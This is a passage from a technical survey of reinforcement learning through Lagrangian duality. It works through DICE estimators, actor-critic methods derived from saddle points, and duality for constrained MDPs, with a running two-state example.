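| 0.25 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.80 | 2.22 |

With the quadratic penalty, every α up to ¼ gives exactly the best policy. The KL penalty never does, because its infinite slope at zero keeps some weight on every state-action pair with positive q.

A bound takes two lines. Let d_α be the penalised optimum and d* the occupancy of a best policy. Since d* is also feasible, its penalised return is no higher than that of d_α, and therefore

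J(π*) − J(π_α) ≤ α·[D_f(d*‖q) − D_f(d_α‖q)] ≤ α·D_f(d*‖q).

For the KL penalty and α = 0.5, the last expression is 0.5·0.82 = 0.41, while the actual loss is 0.07. If every pair has reference probability at least β, the KL divergence is at most log(1/β), so setting α = ε/log(1/β) keeps the loss to at most ε. With 50 states, two actions and a uniform reference, log(1/β) is 4.6, and an α of about 0.002 is small enough to guarantee a loss of at most 0.01. If the reference gives zero probability to a pair that d* uses, the KL divergence is infinite and the bound is uninformative. For the conditional entropy, the same argument bounds the loss by α·log m, where m is the number of actions per state, regardless of the data.

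Nachum, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *AlgaeDICE*, apply the penalty while keeping the policy as a variable. They maximise over π the minimum over ν of

(1−γ)·E[ν(s₀,a₀)] + α·E_q[f*((r(s,a) + γ·E[ν(s′,a′)] − ν(s,a))/α)].

Here ν acts as a critic, and both π and ν optimise the same objective. If ν is optimal for the current policy, the objective's derivative with respect to π is the exact policy gradient for the modified rewards, even though every transition comes from the dataset.

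Simulated and real robots have learned table tennis, tether ball, beer pong and ball-in-a-cup with REPS, but its guarantees came later. Earlier analyses assumed that each round solves the objective exactly and uses the result as the next round's reference. *Near Optimal Policy Optimization via REPS* (Pacchiano, Lee and colleagues, 2021) analyses gradient descent on a single objective. It bounds the loss of the recovered policy by a multiple of the sum of absolute flow errors, which is the size of the gradient. Accelerated gradient descent with exact gradients needs on the order of 1/((1−γ)²ε) steps to come within ε of the penalised optimum, and 1/((1−γ)²ε²) steps for the original problem. The original problem takes more steps because it requires a smaller α, which makes the log-mean-exp more sharply curved.

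With sampled transitions, Pacchiano and colleagues' sample bound for the original problem is about 1/((1−γ)⁸ε⁸). Halving ε multiplies this bound by 256, compared with 4 for the primal-dual methods. The analysis also assumes that q covers every state-action pair and that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency. They leave open whether methods that use only V can achieve faster rates.

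### The cost: one next state is not enough

Samples are harder to use partly because the expected next value is now inside a convex function. Suppose that V(s) = 1, the discount is 1/2, and an action gives reward 0 and leads with equal probability to a state with value 0 or a state with value 4. Then e is 0 on average, but a single sample gives −1 or +1. With the quadratic penalty and α = 1, the correct term is 0, but the one-sample terms average ½. In general, a convex function of a noisy estimate is too high on average, and here the excess is the variance of the sampled e divided by 2α.

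With the KL penalty, averaging exp(e/α) over single samples gives α·log cosh(1/α) instead of 0. This excess is 0.66 for α = ½ and 0.93 for α = 0.1, and as α shrinks it approaches 1, the value e would have if the good outcome always happened. The action is therefore overvalued because some of its outcomes are lucky. A smaller α reduces the loss in the earlier bound but makes this error worse.

The bias persists with more data if each state-action pair occurs only once, as is typical when states are continuous. Nachum and Dai note that many methods ignore this bias. Deterministic transitions avoid it when the objective involves only V, as in the two-state example. AlgaeDICE and DualDICE also average over the next action, so a random policy can cause the bias even then.

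One remedy is to undo part of the elimination. DualDICE writes the square as a maximum over a second function ζ, which gives

min over ν, max over ζ: E_q[(ν(s,a) − γ·ν(s′,a′))·ζ(s,a) − ½·ζ(s,a)²] − (1−γ)·E[ν(s₀,a₀)].

The next value again appears linearly, so a single sample gives unbiased gradients, and the optimal ζ is the ratio. The problem is again a game, but it is strictly concave in ζ.

The other remedy is to fit Q(s,a) to r + γ·V(s′) by least squares and put Q(s,a) − V(s) inside the convex function. The fit averages over next states before the convex function acts, provided Q is flexible enough and fitted well.

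### Learning from fixed datasets in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent DICE methods for fixed datasets combine this second remedy with a semi-gradient, which ignores the gradient through the next state's value when updating V. They also replace the starting distribution with the states in the data. The semi-gradient makes training more stable, because V(s) and V(s′) otherwise pull the update in conflicting directions, but the resulting method solves a different problem.

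Setting the derivative with respect to V(s) to zero now gives Σ_a q(a|s)·w(s,a) = 1 in every state, so the learned w is the ratio of action probabilities, π(a|s)/q(a|s), not the ratio of visit frequencies. V no longer enforces the flow constraints. Kim and colleagues proved this, and *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reached the same result. In the two-state example, the action ratios of "move from A, stay in B" are both 2, and using them as ratios of visit frequencies gives a return of ¼·2·3 = 1.5 instead of 2.25.

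Kim and colleagues recover the missing state ratios by solving a second penalised program with the policy fixed, where the penalty does not change the solution. They then estimate the returns of learned policies on three simulated robots. The table gives the root mean square errors.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action ratios alone | 90.62 | 87.58 | 111.63 |
| Action ratios with recovered state ratios | 20.70 | 26.44 | 9.20 |
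| DualDICE | 58.08 | 162.81 | 20.53 |

The correction matters most when a policy must keep its costs below a limit, because the algorithm estimates those costs from the same ratios. On a benchmark of 38 such tasks, the full method kept the average cost within the limit on every task and outperformed the other methods on 27. COptiDICE, an earlier method that uses the full gradient, exceeded the limit on average in all three groups of tasks.

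Xu and colleagues also recover the state ratios, but they then try to reduce the penalty's effect on the best policy. Their method, iterative dual RL, discards the transitions whose ratio is zero and solves the penalised problem again on the rest. Discarding transitions by action ratios alone would be risky, because it can cut a trajectory in the middle and leave a state without a successor whose value the algorithm can use. Xu and colleagues interpret each round as replacing the reference with the previous solution, which brings q closer to d* and so lowers the bound α·D_f(d*‖q). In an idealised version on the two-state example, with the quadratic penalty and α = ½, the first three rounds give returns of 2.17, 2.23 and 2.25. Iterative dual RL matched or beat the methods they compared it with on standard benchmarks and on deliberately corrupted demonstrations.

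DualDICE was still in use as a baseline in September 2026. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) runs DualDICE's original saddle-point objective on simulated robot manipulation tasks and reports that some of the estimated ratios came out negative. A true ratio of visit frequencies cannot be negative, but with the quadratic penalty the DualDICE objective does not prevent an imperfectly trained ζ from going below zero.

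## How does the saddle point explain actor-critic methods?

Actor-critic methods keep a policy, the actor, and a learned value function, the critic, and use the critic's estimates to update the actor. They are usually derived from the policy gradient theorem, without a linear program. The theorem also follows from the Lagrangian for a fixed policy, and this derivation shows which of the critic's errors matter.

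### The policy gradient as a derivative at a saddle point

For a fixed policy π, the program over Q has the Lagrangian

L(d,π,Q) = (1−γ)·E[Q(s₀,a₀)] + Σ d(s,a)·[r(s,a) + γ·E[Q(s',a')] − Q(s,a)],

where π picks a₀ and a'. Its value at the saddle point (d^π, Q^π) is J(π). Suppose that the policy depends on some parameters, and let ∇ stand for the derivative with respect to them. Changing the parameters changes L directly, and it also moves the saddle point.

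By Danskin's theorem, the derivative of an optimised quantity equals the derivative of the objective with the optimising variables held fixed at their optimum, so the movement of the optimum can be ignored. For example, the minimum over x of (x − θ)² + 3θ is 3θ, which has derivative 3 with respect to θ. Differentiating the original expression with x held fixed at its optimum, x = θ, also gives 3.

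Nachum and Dai apply the theorem to L. The policy occurs in two places, where it picks a₀ and where it picks a'. Differentiating both gives

Σ_s [(1−γ)·μ0(s) + γ·Σ P(s|s',a')·d^π(s',a')]·Σ_a Q^π(s,a)·∇π(a|s).

By the flow constraint, the bracket equals d^π(s). Hence

∇J(π) = Σ_s d^π(s)·Σ_a Q^π(s,a)·∇π(a|s),

which is the policy gradient theorem. The probabilities in each state always sum to 1, so their derivatives sum to 0, and subtracting V^π(s) from Q^π(s,a) changes nothing. Actors can therefore use advantages, and the temporal difference of one transition is a noisy estimate of an advantage.

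In the two-state example, let p be the probability of moving from A under a policy that otherwise always stays. At p = 0, state A has mass ½ and moving from it is better than staying by 3 − 2 = 1, so the derivative of J is ½. Runs that start in A contribute ¼ through their first step, and later visits to A contribute the other ¼.

Nachum and Dai use strong duality because L has two optimising players, Q and d. The maximum over d is infinite whenever Q violates a constraint, so Danskin's theorem does not apply directly to one player at a time. Strong duality makes the min-max equal to the max-min, which gives a single pair that is optimal for both players. The performance difference lemma gives the same result without strong duality. As a policy σ approaches π, d^σ approaches d^π, and the lemma's formula for J(σ) − J(π) gives the policy gradient.

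L is a doubly robust estimate of return, but its gradient with respect to the policy is not. If d^π is exact and Q = 0, L still equals J(π), but the estimated gradient is zero. If Q^π is exact and d is wrong, only the state weights in the gradient are wrong. Each weight is at least (1−γ)·μ0(s), so a policy with a separate entry for every state and action still improves in every state with a positive starting probability. Errors in the action values therefore harm the actor more than errors in the state frequencies.

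Nachum and Dai point out that writing d as w·D gives this exact gradient from recorded transitions, provided that Q and w are optimal for the current policy. AlgaeDICE does this for its modified rewards.

### Two kinds of critic

An ordinary critic learns to predict. After each transition it reduces the squared temporal-difference error,

(r + γ·V(s') − V(s))²,

while treating r + γ·V(s') as a fixed target. If the data come from the current policy, it settles at V^π. The actor maximises the return, so the two components have different objectives, and Dai and colleagues object that it is not entirely clear how such a critic should be trained to help the actor.

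In the game on L(V,d), the critic minimises L over V and the actor maximises it over d. At the saddle point, V equals V* in every state that the best policy visits (up to a constant if d must sum to 1). The table compares the steps of an ordinary on-policy actor-critic method with moves in this game.

| Step | Is it a move in the game? |
|---|---|
| The actor raises the probability of actions with positive advantage | Yes: at V = V^π, the derivative of L with respect to d(s,a) is the advantage |
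| The actor gathers data with its current policy | Only in part: this resets the state weights to the true frequencies, whereas a player maximising L would favour states with large advantages |
| The critic reduces its squared error | No: the derivative of L with respect to V(s) is the flow error, which contains no rewards |

The policy "always stay", with V = (2, 6), shows the difference. Here d^π obeys the flow constraints, so L does not depend on V and a saddle-point critic can rest at any V, whereas the ordinary critic rests only at V^π.

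Suppose the actor now switches to moving from A while the state weights stay at (½, ½). The temporal difference for moving is 1, so the ordinary critic raises V(A) towards 3 and leaves V(B) at 6. The flow errors are −¼ at A and ¼ at B, so a gradient step of size 2 on L takes the saddle-point critic to (2.5, 5.5). This lowers V(B), which was already correct, but only the difference between the two values matters when d sums to 1. The difference has fallen from 4 to 3, which is the difference in V*.

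Ordinary actor-critic is therefore closer to policy iteration than to gradient play on L, because the critic estimates V^π and the actor shifts the policy toward actions for which V^π violates the Bellman inequality.

### Natural gradients and trust regions as mirror steps

The actor's step does have a counterpart in the optimisation of L. Mirror descent with the KL divergence takes a linear gain and charges for moving away from the current distribution. Applied to the policy in a single state, it maximises

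Σ_a π(a|s)·A(s,a) − (1/η)·KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_old(·|s)),

where A(s,a) is the advantage under the old policy and η is the step size. The solution is

π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s)·exp(η·A(s,a)).

With an accurate critic, this is the natural policy gradient update for a policy with one entry per state and action. *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (Hamza and Chen, 2026) uses Q instead of the advantage. The two forms are equivalent because V^π(s) cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. As η grows, the update approaches policy iteration.

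The policy that flips a coin in both states has V^π = (1.5, 2.5). Staying in A has advantage 0.25 and moving has −0.25, because a policy that keeps leaving B gains little from going there. With η = 1, the first update lowers the probability of moving from A from 0.5 to 0.38, which is the wrong direction, and raises the probability of staying in B to 0.97. Moving from A is then better than staying by 0.63, and the second update raises its probability to 0.53. With V* as the critic, the first update would have raised it to 0.62. This is why a critic that aims at V* is attractive, although V* is unknown at the start.

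Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, puts a limit on the KL divergence instead of charging for it. Let g be the gradient of the expected gain with respect to the policy's parameters, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence. A linear approximation of the gain and a quadratic one of the limit give the problem of choosing a parameter change Δ to

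maximise g·Δ subject to ½·Δ·HΔ ≤ δ.

Its Lagrangian has the solution Δ = H⁻¹g/λ, with multiplier λ = √(g·H⁻¹g/(2δ)). This is a natural gradient step with 1/λ in place of η. TRPO fixes how far the policy may move, which determines the step size, while a mirror step fixes the step size, which determines how far the policy moves. Pasula (2020), in *Lagrangian Duality in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that TRPO avoids inverting H by solving for H⁻¹g with the conjugate gradient method, then shortens the step with a line search if necessary.

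TRPO is only approximately a mirror step on the occupancy program. An exact step with the conditional entropy penalty would weight the KL term by the new policy's state frequencies, and the exponent in its closed-form solution would contain the value function of the penalised problem. TRPO uses the old policy's state frequencies and values instead. Pasula credits this comparison and the closed form to earlier work on regularised MDPs.

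### Dual Actor-Critic

Dual Actor-Critic, a 2017 algorithm by Dai and colleagues, trains a neural-network policy on the Lagrangian. It starts from the version with separate state weights α and policy π, which has a convergence theory only when V and d are tables. Dai and colleagues give three reasons why optimizing this version directly fails with function approximation, and the algorithm has a remedy for each.

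One problem is the bias of a one-step temporal difference, which relies heavily on an inaccurate V(s'). The remedy is to let the policy act for k+1 steps before consulting V:

L_k(V,α,π) = (1−γ^(k+1))·μ0·V + E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + … + γ^k·r_k + γ^(k+1)·V(s_{k+1}) − V(s₀)],

where s₀ comes from α and π picks all the actions. Setting k = 0 gives back the one-step Lagrangian. In the experiments γ was 0.995, so an error in the later value counted with weight 0.995 for k = 0 and 0.77 for k = 50. The price is more variance, since the estimate contains more random rewards.

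With k > 0, the problem is no longer a linear program, and L_k is not concave in the policy because it contains a product of k+1 action probabilities. The duality gap is still zero. For any α and π, the minimum over V is at most L_k(V*,α,π). The expectation in L_k cannot be positive at V*, because no policy earns more than V*(s₀) from s₀. The minimum is therefore at most (1−γ^(k+1))·μ0·V*. An optimal policy with matching state weights attains this bound, since L_k then takes the same value for every V. In the two-state example with k = 1, the value of the game is ¾·4.5 = 3.375, and the matching state weights are ⅜ for A and ⅝ for B.

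Another problem is the loss of convexity once V is a nonlinear function of its parameters. Methods for constrained problems rely on duality holding at least near the solution, and a nonlinear V can break it. Dai and colleagues add a term they call path regularisation,

η_V·E[(return observed under π_b from s − V(s))²],

where s comes from μ0 and π_b is a behaviour policy, in practice the latest policy. It pulls V towards V^{π_b}, which is where an ordinary critic would go.

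For tables and k = 0, the regularised minimum over V has a simple form:

V(s) = V^{π_b}(s) − (flow error at s)/(2·η_V·μ0(s)).

If the state weights match the policy, all flow errors are zero and V is exactly V^{π_b}. The practical critic therefore differs from an ordinary one only to the extent that α violates the flow constraints. Dai and colleagues describe V as an interpolation between the value functions of the optimal and behaviour policies, and stress that it does not estimate the value of the current policy.

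They also prove that the regularisation leaves the solution unchanged for a suitable η_V. The proof replaces the penalty with a ball around V^{π_b} that is large enough to contain V*. In the two-state example, however, a penalty with a fixed strength does change the solution. If π_b chooses actions uniformly at random in both states and η_V = 0.1, the optimal state weights are 0.15 and 0.85 instead of ¼ and ¾, although the optimal policy is the same. When η_V is ¼ or more, all the weight goes to B and the solution no longer determines the action in A. The distortion disappears as π_b approaches an optimal policy, which is a good reason to keep updating π_b.

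The remaining problem is a biased policy gradient when V is poorly fitted. Simultaneous gradient play would take one step on V for each step on the policy. Dual Actor-Critic instead minimises over V by stochastic gradient descent before each policy step, so that Danskin's theorem applies. The gradient for the policy is then

E[(multi-step temporal difference)·Σ_i ∇log π(a_i|s_i)],

with the sum running over the k+1 actions.

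The policy step is the KL-penalised step described earlier, so it coincides with the natural policy gradient. Dai and colleagues call it a penalty version of TRPO. Adding a squared penalty gives the state weights a closed form. Each starting state gets a fixed minimum weight, plus an extra weight proportional to its average multi-step temporal difference when that average is positive, so starting states count for more when V underestimates their value. Dai and colleagues note that this resembles prioritised replay, a heuristic that samples transitions with large errors more often.

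### What the 2017 experiments found

Dai and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated control tasks, mostly with robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They compared it with TRPO and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also discourages large policy changes. The table shows the average final rewards.

| Task | Dual Actor-Critic | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −155 | −267 | −245 |
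| InvertedDoublePendulum | 8599 | 1776 | 3071 |
| Swimmer | 235 | 223 | 233 |
| Hopper | 2984 | 2376 | 2484 |
| HalfCheetah | 3041 | 2249 | 2347 |
| Walker | 4104 | 3315 | 2839 |

Each result is an average over five random seeds, and the learning curves show 50% confidence intervals. These intervals miss the true mean half the time. With five runs, they extend about 0.74 standard errors to each side, compared with 2.78 for a 95% interval. Even if two methods were equally good, their 50% intervals would not overlap in about a third of comparisons.

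The difference of 2 points on Swimmer is therefore not evidence of an advantage. The gap on InvertedDoublePendulum is much larger and probably real. Chance would produce an ordering in which all five runs of one method beat all five runs of another only once in 252 cases. But the table of final scores gives only averages, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

Uneven tuning is another reason for caution. Dai and colleagues chose the step size from three values for all three algorithms, but Dual Actor-Critic had three further settings with four candidate values each, or 64 combinations. They used the baseline implementations that had scored best in an earlier comparison, which guards against weak baselines but does not make up for the extra tuning of Dual Actor-Critic.

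The ablation study covered InvertedDoublePendulum, Swimmer and Hopper. The version with none of the three remedies did worst. Incomplete fitting of V slowed learning, and the versions without path regularisation did not reach the best policy. Results improved as k rose from 0 to 10 to 50. The version "without multi-step" also lacked path regularisation, so the study does not measure what path regularisation adds to a one-step objective.

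Dai and colleagues conjecture that the large gain on InvertedDoublePendulum arises because a critic aimed at V* helps in unstable systems, where the current policy's data lie far from good trajectories. The experiments do not test this conjecture, because none of the ablations replaced the saddle-point critic with an ordinary one. The paper is best read as showing that the Lagrangian can train a competitive policy once it has enough support.

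### Why ordinary actor-critic converges

Most convergence theory concerns ordinary critics. According to *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (2026), Konda and Tsitsiklis gave the first proof in 1999. They used two timescales, with the actor's steps shrinking faster than the critic's, so that the policy changes slowly enough for the critic to track V^π. The proof guarantees a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but not an optimal policy.

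Later work on methods that update the actor and critic at the same speed showed that about 1/ε² samples are enough to make the squared gradient at most ε. A gradient domination lemma bounds the loss in return by a multiple of the gradient's length, so guaranteeing a loss of ε requires a squared gradient of about ε², which raises the bound to about 1/ε⁴ samples.

In May 2026 Hamza and Chen obtained 1/ε², up to logarithms, for the loss itself. Their algorithm learns from one long trajectory that a fixed behaviour policy generates. At each step it

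1. moves the policy a small fraction ω of the way towards an improved policy, such as the natural policy gradient update;
2. corrects one entry of Q with the temporal difference, using step size α and averaging over the new policy's next action.

Both step sizes shrink at the same rate, and the guarantee covers the last policy rather than an average. It mainly assumes that some policy can eventually get from every state to every other state. The behaviour policy must also give every action a positive probability. Earlier analyses of such methods either needed about 1/ε⁶ samples or assumed independent samples and feature conditions that tabular problems violate.

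Their proof follows two errors, the actor's distance from the optimum and the critic's distance from the current policy's values. The actor's error satisfies

‖Q* − Q^{π_{t+1}}‖ ≤ (1 − ω(1−γ))·‖Q* − Q^{π_t}‖ + (2ω/(1−γ))·‖Q_t − Q^{π_t}‖ + (error from an imperfectly greedy step),

where ‖·‖ is the largest absolute entry. With an exact critic, a greedy step and ω = 1, this is policy iteration's contraction by γ. The critic's error also shrinks by a constant fraction of α per step, apart from noise and a term for the moving target that is proportional to ω. If ω/α is small enough, each error's own contraction outweighs what it adds to the other, and their sum goes to zero.

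When both players follow gradients of L, neither player's error shrinks on its own near the saddle point, as in the x·y game. An ordinary critic instead minimizes a squared error, which contracts the critic's error on its own. In this analysis, ordinary actor-critic is stable because of that squared-error update, which is not a gradient step on L.

The rate in ε is the best possible up to logarithms, but the other factors are not. The better of Hamza and Chen's two bounds contains 1/(1−γ)¹⁴, which is 10²⁸ for γ = 0.99, while the lower bound for a generator contains only 1/(1−γ)³. They expect that closing the gap would require improvements such as variance reduction.

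If the speeds are reversed, so that the actor is fast and the critic slow, the policy is almost greedy with respect to the current values whenever the critic updates. The critic therefore follows value iteration towards V* instead of tracking V^π. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) proves a sample complexity bound of 1/ε² for such a method with function approximation. Single-timescale actor-critic has the same rate, but the paper argues, citing earlier work, that separating the speeds guarantees stable iterates and using a single timescale does not.

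### The critic as a follower

The actor's objective depends on the critic, whose best response depends on the actor. *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a Stackelberg game, in which the actor, as leader, commits first and the critic, as follower, responds optimally. This view suggests modifying ordinary actor-critic by training the critic to its best response before each actor step and updating the actor with a hypergradient, which includes the policy's effect on that response.

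In the two-state example, suppose the actor's objective is the critic's average value at the start, (1−γ)·E[Q(s₀,a₀)]. At "always stay", differentiating this objective with Q held fixed gives ¼, half of the true gradient. The extra term supplies the other ¼, which comes from the change in Q^π. In the derivation from the Lagrangian, this is the term weighted by d^π, because the multipliers measure how a change in the constraints affects the optimum. An actor that has an exact critic and samples states from its own visits therefore needs no hypergradient. The hypergradient matters when the critic is approximate or the states come from somewhere else.

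Prakash and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm reaches in polynomial time a point that meets the necessary conditions for a local equilibrium of this game. They assume that the critic's objective is linearly parametrised. This is a much weaker guarantee than Hamza and Chen's, which ensures a near-optimal policy but applies only to the tabular case.

### Where saddle-point critics are in use

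Hamza and Chen write that the critic typically evaluates the policy by temporal differences or by averaging observed returns, and that practitioners often prefer smooth updates such as TRPO and PPO because they stabilise the policy. Nachum and Dai give the instability of the plain Lagrangian as a reason to avoid it.

Saddle-point critics are more common where the learner cannot collect new data. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration from a Primal-Dual Lens*, list off-policy evaluation, confidence intervals, imitation learning and learning from fixed datasets as areas that have used the primal-dual formulation. With a fixed dataset, solving directly for V* and d* avoids evaluating every candidate policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) reports that the data for an algorithm of this type need to cover only the best policy, but its function families must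 contain V* and the ratio of d* to the data frequencies. The algorithm also needs a strong penalty to exclude degenerate solutions, so its sample bound grows like 1/ε⁶. Faster rates usually require further assumptions.

Yang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally studied the primal-dual formulation for learners that collect their own data. Their method, value-incentivized actor-critic, uses the Lagrangian to encourage exploration. For a task with a fixed number of steps, it maximises the value at the start over both Q and the policy, subject to the Bellman equations for that policy. With complete knowledge of the task, only Q^π satisfies these equations, so maximising over Q gives the same result as minimising.

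With a quadratic penalty of strength β on the multipliers, the inner minimisation turns each expected Bellman error e into −e²/(2β), so the objective becomes the value at the start minus a weighted sum of squared Bellman errors on the data. A second fitted function corrects the bias from having only one next state per sample. The actor and critic maximise this same objective, and the ordinary critic's squared error comes from the penalty on the multipliers.

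The error term does not limit Q where there are no data. If the learner has never stayed in B, the objective lets Q(B,stay) rise as far as the function family allows, and the policy then sends the learner to B to try staying there. In MDPs whose rewards and transitions are linear in F known features, with H steps per episode, Yang and colleagues prove that the total loss over T episodes is at most about F·H²·√T. The average loss per episode therefore falls below ε after about F²H⁴/ε² episodes. The guarantee assumes that the learner solves the joint optimisation exactly in each episode, which gradient steps on neural networks do not ensure.

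## Does the gap stay zero when the policy must also obey limits?

Many tasks have a second total that the policy must keep within bounds. A wireless network controller, for example, may seek the highest throughput while keeping average connectivity above a target. A constrained MDP models such a task by adding a cost c(s,a) and a limit b to an ordinary MDP. The problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b, where C(π) = Σ d^π(s,a)·c(s,a).

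C(π) is the normalised discounted cost, defined in the same way as the return J(π). Changing the sign turns a minimum requirement, such as the one on connectivity, into an upper limit.

### One more linear constraint

The cost is linear in the occupancy measure d, so the limit adds one linear inequality, Σ d(s,a)·c(s,a) ≤ b, to the occupancy program. Every feasible d still comes from a policy, and policies that use the history still do no better than policies that use only the current state. The program is still linear, so the duality gap is zero whenever some policy meets the limit. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, credit this formulation to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs.

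In the two-state example, let staying in B cost 1 and everything else cost 0, and set the limit to 0.6. The policy may then spend at most 0.6 of its discounted time staying in B. The best policy so far, "move from A, stay in B", breaks the limit because it spends 0.75 of its discounted time there.

With x = d(A,move) and z = d(B,move) as before, the return is 2 + x − 5z and the cost is ½ + x − 2z. The limit requires x ≤ 0.1 + 2z, so the return is at most 2.1 − 3z. The optimum is x = 0.1 and z = 0, with a return of 2.1. The optimal occupancy is 0.3 for staying in A, 0.1 for moving from A and 0.6 for staying in B. Normalising within each state gives a policy that moves from A with probability 0.1/0.4 = ¼ and always stays in B.

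The optimal policy may have to randomise. When the limit holds exactly, it adds an equation to the program, so a corner can have one more positive entry than there are states. With one limit, some optimal policy therefore randomises between two actions in at most one state.

The return is still not concave in π, and Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that the set of permitted policies can also be non-convex, in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*. The set is non-convex in the example. The optimal policy has a cost of 0.6, and so does the policy that always moves from A and stays in B with probability 6/7, but the policy halfway between them has a cost of 0.616, which exceeds the limit.

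### The price of the limit

Giving the limit a multiplier λ ≥ 0 leads to the Lagrangian

J(π) − λ·[C(π) − b].

For a fixed λ, this is the return of an ordinary MDP with rewards r − λ·c, plus the constant λ·b. In the example, staying in B has reward 3 − λ, so the earlier results on changing that reward give the best policy for every λ.

| Multiplier λ | Best policy for the new rewards | Maximum of the Lagrangian |
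|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | move from A, stay in B | 2.25 − 0.15·λ |
| 1 to 2.5 | always stay | 2 + 0.1·λ |
| 2.5 or more | stay in A, move from B | 0.75 + 0.6·λ |

The last column is the dual function, which is an upper bound on the constrained optimum for every λ. Its minimum is 2.1, at λ = 1. The gap is zero, as linear programming duality requires.

The multiplier is the rate at which the best return rises as the limit b is raised. For example, raising b from 0.6 to 0.61 raises the best return by 0.01. The best return is 0.75 + 2.5b for b up to ½, 1.5 + b for b from ½ to ¾, and 2.25 for larger b, where the limit no longer matters.

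An algorithm that searches for λ needs to know how large it can be. Slater's condition, which requires a policy that meets the limit with room to spare, provides a bound. Suppose that some policy π̄ has C(π̄) ≤ b − ξ with ξ > 0. The dual function at the optimal multiplier λ* equals the optimal return J*, and it is at least the Lagrangian of π̄, which is at least J(π̄) + λ*·ξ. Hence

λ* ≤ (J* − J(π̄))/ξ.

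Ding and colleagues use this bound to keep λ in a fixed interval. In the example, "always stay" leaves 0.1 of the allowance unused and loses 0.1 of return, so λ* ≤ 0.1/0.1 = 1, which is exact. "Stay in A, move from B" leaves 0.6 unused and loses 1.35 of return, which gives the weaker bound 1.35/0.6 = 2.25.

A finite MDP has a zero gap even without Slater's condition, but the set of optimal multipliers may then be unbounded. If the limit is 0, no policy can satisfy it strictly, so Slater's condition fails. The best return is then 0.75, and every λ ≥ 2.5 is optimal.

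### The zero-gap theorem

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove the result for continuous states and actions, assuming bounded rewards and Slater's condition. Their proof averages the occupancies of the best policies for two different limits. The average is the occupancy of some policy, whose cost stays within the average of the two limits and whose return is the average of the two returns. The best return is therefore a concave function of the limit.

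A concave function lies below its tangent lines. If λ* is the slope of a tangent at b, then every policy satisfies

J(π) ≤ J* + λ*·[C(π) − b],

so the Lagrangian at λ* never exceeds J*, and the gap is zero. Slater's condition ensures that b is not at the very end of the range of achievable limits, where the tangent could be vertical. In the example the tangent is the line 1.5 + C(π), and the two policies that are best on either side of λ = 1 both lie on it.

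Paternain and colleagues also consider policies represented by a neural network. Suppose the network can approximate any policy so that, in every state, the absolute differences in action probabilities add up to at most ε. The occupancies then differ by at most ε/(1−γ) in total, so a sufficiently flexible network loses almost nothing. The factor 1/(1−γ) matters for long horizons, since with γ = 0.99 an error of 0.001 in the policy can become 0.1 in the occupancy.

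### Restrictions that reopen the gap

The argument fails if only deterministic policies are allowed, because it averages occupancies, and the average of two deterministic policies' occupancies does not in general come from a deterministic policy. In the example, three deterministic policies meet the limit, and the best of them, "always stay", has a return of 2. The dual function is the same as before, because for every λ some deterministic policy maximizes the Lagrangian. Its minimum is therefore still 2.1, which leaves a gap of 0.1.

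A deterministic policy can still be preferable when random behavior is undesirable. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Finding the best deterministic policy under a limit on expected cost is NP-hard, so an efficient exact algorithm is unlikely to exist, but the paper presents a polynomial-time algorithm that comes as close to the optimum as desired.

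The gap is also zero for deterministic policies if no single state ever has positive probability, either at the start or after a transition. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proves that deterministic policies then attain the same combinations of return and cost as randomised ones. Randomness in the state can replace randomness in the policy. If every visit to A came with a random number between 0 and 1 as part of the state, the rule "move if the number is below ¼" would be deterministic and would have the same effect as the randomised policy. Noise in physical systems often makes it reasonable to assume that no single state has positive probability.

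Uncertainty about the transition probabilities can also make the gap positive. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example MDP in which the policy must do well under the worst transition probabilities in a given range. The worst case for the reward differs from the worst case for the limit, so no single occupancy measure describes both. If the range contains only one value, the gap is zero.

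Even the randomised optimum meets the limit only on average over runs. In the example, runs that start in B have a cost of 1, and runs that start in A have an average cost of 0.2. If every run must stay within 0.6, the problem needs a different kind of constraint.

### The recovery problem

Paternain and colleagues conclude that one can solve the constrained problem exactly through its dual. The dual gives the optimal value, but finding an optimal policy takes more work. At λ = 1, every policy that stays in B maximises the Lagrangian, at 2.1, whatever its probability of moving from A. "Always stay" leaves 0.1 of the allowance unused and earns only 2, while "move from A, stay in B" earns 2.25 but exceeds the limit by 0.15. Complementary slackness requires a cost of exactly 0.6 when λ is positive, and among these policies only the one that moves from A with probability ¼ has that cost.

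*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this difficulty is common. The optimal policies are always among the maximisers of the Lagrangian at λ*. But the Lagrangian is the return of an ordinary MDP, so it always has a deterministic maximiser. Whenever the limit forces optimal policies to randomise, the Lagrangian therefore has several maximisers, and an ordinary learning algorithm may pick one that is not optimal for the constrained problem.

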